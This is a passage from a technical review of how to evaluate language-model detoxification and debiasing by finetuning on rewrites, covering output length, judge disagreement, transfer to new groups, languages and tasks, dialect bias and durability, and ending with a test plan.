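The outputs being compared should also be equally long. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of starting an insult at each token. Then 9.5% of its 20-token outputs would contain an insult, compared with 4.9% of its 10-token outputs. A model that learned from short rewrites to write endings half as long would therefore seem about half as toxic, even if its chance of starting an insult at each token hadn't changed.

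The length of the generated text can also change measured bias. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue the openings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women. The text about women was 1.07 times as toxic as the text about men when GPT-2 generated 10 new tokens, and 1.43 times as toxic when it generated 50. To control for this, researchers can score the same number of tokens from each model and report separately how often each model stops early.

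The same experiments show why a second judge is useful. For one set of GPT-3 (2020) continuations, Detoxify rated the text about women 1.83 times as toxic as the text about men, while Perspective rated it 0.85 times as toxic. The two judges disagreed about which group the model treated worse, although both were built from Jigsaw's data. On prompts from HONEST, both rated the text about women as more toxic, by 22% and 30%. Since two judges can agree on one set of prompts and disagree on another, researchers should have both score the control and the rewrite-trained model on every set they use.

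## Testing whether the gain holds outside the training data

A gain that beats a control over several seeds may still be limited to text that resembles the rewrites. Anyone who finetunes a model on a few thousand rewrites hopes it will also behave better on prompts, groups, languages and tasks that the rewrites didn't cover. Transfer to one of these is weak evidence of transfer to the others, so researchers have to test each separately.

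### Groups missing from the rewrites

Shao and colleagues ran the clearest test on a new group, using HSPD, their method for rewriting toxic text. Their rewrites covered statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They tested the finetuned models on ToxiGen prompts about these four categories and about disability, which the rewrites did not cover. The table shows toxicity probability, again with 25 continuations per prompt.

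| Model | Trained categories, before and after | Fall | Disability, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (2019) | 0.54 → 0.18 | 67% | 0.40 → 0.19 | 53% |
| OPT 6.7B (2022) | 0.79 → 0.16 | 80% | 0.84 → 0.19 | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 0.59 → 0.16 | 73% | 0.55 → 0.18 | 67% |
| Falcon 7B (2023) | 0.59 → 0.13 | 78% | 0.56 → 0.15 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 0.39 → 0.20 | 49% | 0.41 → 0.25 | 39% |
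| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.55 → 0.20 | 64% | 0.54 → 0.24 | 56% |

Most of the gain carried over to disability, although toxicity fell less there in all six models. The difference was largest for GPT2-XL, but that model started out less toxic about disability and ended at almost the same level on both sets of prompts.

Some of the shortfall on disability seems to come from what the rewrites covered. With UniDetox, the competing method that finetunes on synthetic text, toxicity fell by a larger percentage for disability than for the other categories in all four older models, so the disability prompts weren't simply harder to improve. In Llama 3.1, however, UniDetox also did worse on disability. In GPT2-XL's output, words typical of the original hate speech became 40% rarer on the trained categories and 31% rarer on disability.

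This is still a fairly easy test. The rewrites didn't cover disability as a topic, but they replaced many insults that people use against any group, such as "stupid" and "ugly". All the test prompts also came from ToxiGen, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested new categories rather than new sources of text. They didn't train a control, so some of the improvement on disability may come from finetuning itself, which made GPT2-XL's output shorter and more repetitive.

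The evidence is less encouraging for group swaps. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) finetuned instruction-trained models on English sentences from PANDA, the crowd-written dataset of swaps for gender, race and age. They measured bias in other languages, partly with translations of CrowS-Pairs, which covers nine kinds of bias, including religion, disability and nationality. Whether a kind of bias fell depended on which kinds the finetuning data covered.

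The difference between the two results makes sense, because a model that stops writing "stupid" becomes less insulting to everyone, while training on text that pairs "he" and "she" equally often with "engineer" gives it no information about Muslims or wheelchair users.

### Text from new sources

A model may also improve only on prompts from the dataset that supplied its rewrites. In Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting experiment, for example, Llama 3.2 3B improved much more on ToxiGen, the source of its training pairs, than on ParaDetox.

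Classifiers can show the opposite pattern. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to recognise sexism and hate speech. They replaced part of the training data with texts that people had edited to remove or add the sexism or hatred, and kept the size of the dataset the same. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect.

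| Task | Test data | Original posts only | With edited posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Same source as training | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Sexism | New source | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | Same source as training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Hate speech | New source | 0.63 | 0.66 |

A researcher who tested only on the original source would have concluded that the edits did harm. Sen and colleagues found that the edits made the classifiers rely less on accidental features of the dataset, which help on the original source but not elsewhere. This explanation applies to classifiers, which learn from the contrast between two labels. Plain finetuning of a text generator has no such contrast, so we can't assume rewrites have the same benefit there.

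### From bias scores to real tasks

Tests such as CrowS-Pairs measure which words a model associates with a group. People who use the model for a task care about its decisions, so a lower bias score is useful to them only if those decisions change too.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings is connected to bias in the systems that use them. They made embeddings more or less biased and measured each version with a standard test of whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. Then they trained coreference resolution and hate-speech detection systems on the embeddings and measured how much better each system worked for one group than for another.

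Across hundreds of trained models, the two measures did not reliably correlate. On coreference, one type of embedding showed a moderate positive correlation and another showed none. On Spanish hate speech, the overall results showed no positive correlation for either gender or migrants.

Part of the problem was that the two tests used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with a bias score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference system's F1 score.

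Earlier researchers had found a strong correlation between bias-test scores and task bias when they measured both on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that when the score came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias. A bias test should therefore use text like that in the intended application. CrowS-Pairs may be a poor substitute, since in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) it correlated less than some other measures with bias in predicting occupations, although that comparison included only five models.

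### Finetuning for a task after reducing bias

Correlations don't tell us what happens when someone reduces a model's bias and then finetunes it for a task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried this with RoBERTa (2019). They finetuned it on over 400,000 online biographies to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. For each occupation, they calculated

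ratio = P(correct | "she" biography) / P(correct | "he" biography)

A ratio of 1 means that the classifier recognises women and men in the occupation equally well. Before this finetuning, the researchers reduced RoBERTa's gender bias with SentDebias, which removes a direction associated with gender from the model's representation of text. The bias score fell, but the ratios hardly changed. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

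The biographies themselves seem to explain most of this. A RoBERTa model with random weights instead of pretrained ones learned almost the same pattern of disparities across occupations (correlation 0.93). In a statistical analysis, a 10% increase in an occupation's share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. The model's earlier bias had a much smaller effect.

SentDebias may not remove much bias. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier to detect gender in a model's representations of words such as "nurse" and "warrior". After SentDebias was applied to ALBERT (2019), a relative of BERT, the classifier could still identify the stereotyped gender almost as accurately as before. They also argue that the bias score Steed and colleagues used doesn't suit this method. The biographies experiment may therefore show what happens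 when bias is hidden rather than removed.

Tokpo and colleagues then tested group swaps directly. They took versions of BERT and ALBERT that other researchers had pretrained with swaps, finetuned them on biographies and online comments, and compared how often the classifiers were right for each gender. Swaps in pretraining alone didn't significantly reduce the gap between genders. Swapping words and names in the task data did reduce it, and using swaps at both stages gave the best result.

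Balancing the task data may not be enough. When Steed and colleagues dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she", the disparities stayed almost the same. Dropping biographies leaves the wording of the rest unchanged, whereas swapping gives the classifier the same wording with both genders. The two papers use different models and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

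Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reduced bias through an extra round of finetuning in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Steed and colleagues cite this work as showing that such finetuning can reduce bias in later tasks. However, the Context-CDA models of Parihar and colleagues lost most of their advantage after task finetuning.

### Larger models that people prompt

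Most people now use language models by giving them instructions, without changing their weights. Bias carries over much more consistently when models are used this way. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four instruction-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each sentence in their main test mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

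They compared the choices the models made in response to a prompt against those implied by the models' word probabilities. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model. For other attributes, measured with questions from BBQ, it ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. Training the models to follow instructions also left the pattern of bias mostly intact.

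The correlation can be high even if the amount of bias changes. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B (2024), the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt, but the same occupations remained male or female in the model's choices. In Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 36.9% to 27.8%.

These results are consistent with those from RoBERTa. Finetuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies can overwrite what a model learned earlier, whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Rewrites are therefore more likely to affect a model's decisions when people prompt the finetuned model directly than when they train it again for a task.

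But Sivakumar and colleagues didn't try to reduce bias in the weights, so they can't show that rewrites would change the prompted decisions. Görge and colleagues came closer by running BBQ on models finetuned with group swaps, but in Llama 3.1 8B, control finetuning did better than the swaps. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns in its literature review that a model's bias score can change without changing its later behaviour. The missing experiment is to finetune a current model on rewrites and measure its decisions on a realistic prompted task, with a control.

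### Other languages

Some of the strongest evidence is for transfer between languages, at least with preference pairs. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on the English pairs that Lee and colleagues had made with GPT-2. They gave the models about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages. The prompts were professional translations or sentences that people wrote for a particular culture.

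| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B (2022) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B (2022) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B (2022) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B (2024) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

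The two smallest models improved most. Li and colleagues think this is because they used full finetuning for those two and a form of LoRA for the others, which changed less than 2% of the weights. They also found that a higher learning rate reduced toxicity more but made the text less fluent. All six models had higher perplexity after finetuning, and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23 also produced less varied text. In Aya 23, the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

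English training can affect other languages because a model doesn't store each language separately. Li and colleagues found neurons in mGPT that, across several languages, respond to toxic prompts and promote insults. Training on English pairs made these neurons less active whatever the language of the prompt. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Yang and colleagues found that toxic neurons account for a small share of the improvement in English. In mGPT, the gain was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that the model represents these languages less like English because it saw less text in them.

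Neplenbroek and colleagues found that when English finetuning reduced bias or toxicity in another language, the model also became worse at writing that language. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B continues a German prompt with toxic German text before finetuning and with polite English text afterward. The English text would score as less toxic, but it is useless to someone who wanted German. The researchers therefore scored only continuations in the language of the prompt.

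This check also needs a baseline, because models can differ widely before any finetuning. At that stage, Llama 3.1 8B kept entirely to the prompt's language in 81% of its continuations of harmless non-English sentences, compared with 15% for Llama 3 8B.

The gain also depends on the training method. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments, plain finetuning on harmless text reduced bias, but only preference training reduced toxicity. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, they also tried plain finetuning on the preferred text from each preference pair. The reductions transferred less well to languages with less pretraining data.

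Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, tested plain finetuning on content rewrites. They finetuned Aya Expanse 8B (2024) on 300 neutral rewrites in one language at a time, then had it complete toxic sentences in seven languages. The table shows average Perspective scores from 0 to 100. The average over the seven languages was 23.1 before finetuning.

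| Language of the rewrites | Same language, before | Same language, after | All seven test languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 27.7 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| German | 30.3 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
| Arabic | 20.3 | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| Russian | 22.4 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| English | 22.4 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Chinese | not listed | not listed | 31.3 |
| Hindi | 19.1 | 31.8 | 32.6 |

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the languages' scripts are and how much of each language the model saw in pretraining. But English shares a script with Spanish and German, and the English rewrites didn't help. The Hindi rewrites made the model's Hindi output more toxic, which poor transfer between languages can't explain. With 300 training sentences and no control finetuning, we can't tell whether the rewrites or finetuning itself caused these increases. The test sentences were also the toxic originals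 of the training rewrites, which makes the gains from Spanish and German less impressive.

To reduce toxicity in several languages, it is safer to use preference pairs and include some in each language. English pairs alone may lower the toxicity score, but the model may then answer some users in the wrong language.

### Harmless text about minorities

Reducing toxicity can make a model worse at predicting nontoxic text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that after detoxification with several methods, GPT-2's perplexity rose more on African-American English than on the English of white speakers, and rose disproportionately on harmless text that mentions minority groups. They traced the problem to toxicity datasets in which mentions of minorities and features of their dialects often occur in text labelled toxic. In *Challenges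 in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) reported a similar loss for text by and about marginalised groups.

Content rewrites could avoid this damage by removing the insult and keeping the mention of the group, but rewriters often remove both. In two of the five HSPD rewrites that Shao and colleagues publish as examples, the group disappears. A sentence about "noisy black chicks" loses the word "black", and a threat against a Muslim family becomes an odd sentence about a family with no stated religion. HSPD also removes many non-standard spellings, some of which may belong to a dialect. Shao and colleagues measured the finetuned models' fluency and general knowledge, but not how well the models predict harmless text about the groups in the rewrites.

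The test is simple. Researchers need harmless text about a minority group and similar text about a majority group. They measure perplexity on both before and after finetuning and calculate

D = log(minority after / minority before) − log(majority after / majority before)

If D is zero, finetuning affected both kinds of text equally. If perplexity rises from 20 to 24 on the minority text and from 20 to 21 on the majority text, D is 0.13, so perplexity grew by a factor about 14% larger on the minority text. The control model needs the same test, because ordinary finetuning text may also contain little about minorities.

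ToxiGen was created partly because models can treat the mention of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. Its harmless statements about minorities can be used to train a model not to do this or to test whether it does, but researchers shouldn't use the same statements for both.

### Dialect and polite prejudice

A model can also stop producing open insults while still making prejudiced judgments. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested language models by having them judge the writers of texts in African-American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. When asked about Black people directly, some of the same models gave mostly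 positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote openly about race but had not removed their prejudice against the dialect.

Rewriting is poorly suited to this problem. Swapping words from a list works only if the text names a group, and dialect texts may not. There may also be no harmful statement to rewrite, because the prejudice may appear only in a choice between two job titles. Researchers could pair texts in two dialects and train the model to judge both writers the same way, as Demir and colleagues do for gender and race. Fluent speakers would have to check the pairs, since a careless translation can change the tone or meaning.

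Some prejudice remains even when the prompt names the group. In one test, Shao and colleagues used a prompt claiming that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. After finetuning on HSPD's rewrites, Llama 2 7B continued with "that's how I see it" and GPT2-XL with "according to this perspective". Neither continuation contains an insult or disagrees with the prompt. To detect this, raters have to judge whether a continuation accepts the prompt's claim as well as whether it is rude.

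### Whether the gain survives later finetuning

Developers often finetune a model again after making it safer, for example on customer-service conversations. Preference training may be easy to undo, since Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by strengthening the input patterns of just seven neurons. But they made that change deliberately, and finetuning on ordinary text might not have the same effect.

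The evidence from ordinary finetuning is worrying. Finetuning on everyday requests made most of Hawkins and colleagues' models more toxic, and finetuning on school mathematics removed much of the caution of Maini and colleagues' models. The model pretrained on rewrites, refusals and moral education lost the least caution, which suggests that changes made early in training may last longer. This evidence is indirect, though, because neither experiment started with a model finetuned on rewrites to make it less toxic.

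To test this directly, researchers can take the control model and the model trained on rewrites, finetune both on the same ordinary text, and compare them again:

share of the gain kept = (control later − rewrites later) / (control first − rewrites first)

Suppose the toxic fraction is 10% for the control and 4% for the model trained on rewrites, and more finetuning raises these to 12% and 9%. The difference shrinks from 6 points to 3, so half of the gain survives. Researchers who looked only at the model trained on rewrites would see toxicity rise from 4% to 9% and might conclude that nearly all the benefit was gone.

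Steed and colleagues' results suggest that finetuning on a biased task dataset can produce a biased classifier, whatever the model learned before. A developer who finetunes on such data should therefore rewrite or swap it too.

### A short test plan

1. Before writing any rewrites, set aside one social group and one source of prompts for testing only.
2. Test the original model, the control and the model trained on rewrites on both. Report the toxic fraction as well as the worst of 25 continuations.
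3. Have the models perform the task they are meant for, using inputs that differ only in the social group, and compare their decisions.
4. Repeat the toxicity test in every language that users are likely to write in. Report separately how many answers are in the wrong language, and have fluent speakers read a sample.
5. Measure perplexity on harmless text by and about minority groups and on comparable text by and about majority groups.
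6. Compare the models' judgments of people who write the same thing in different dialects.
7. Finetune the control and the model trained on rewrites on the same ordinary text, then repeat the earlier tests.
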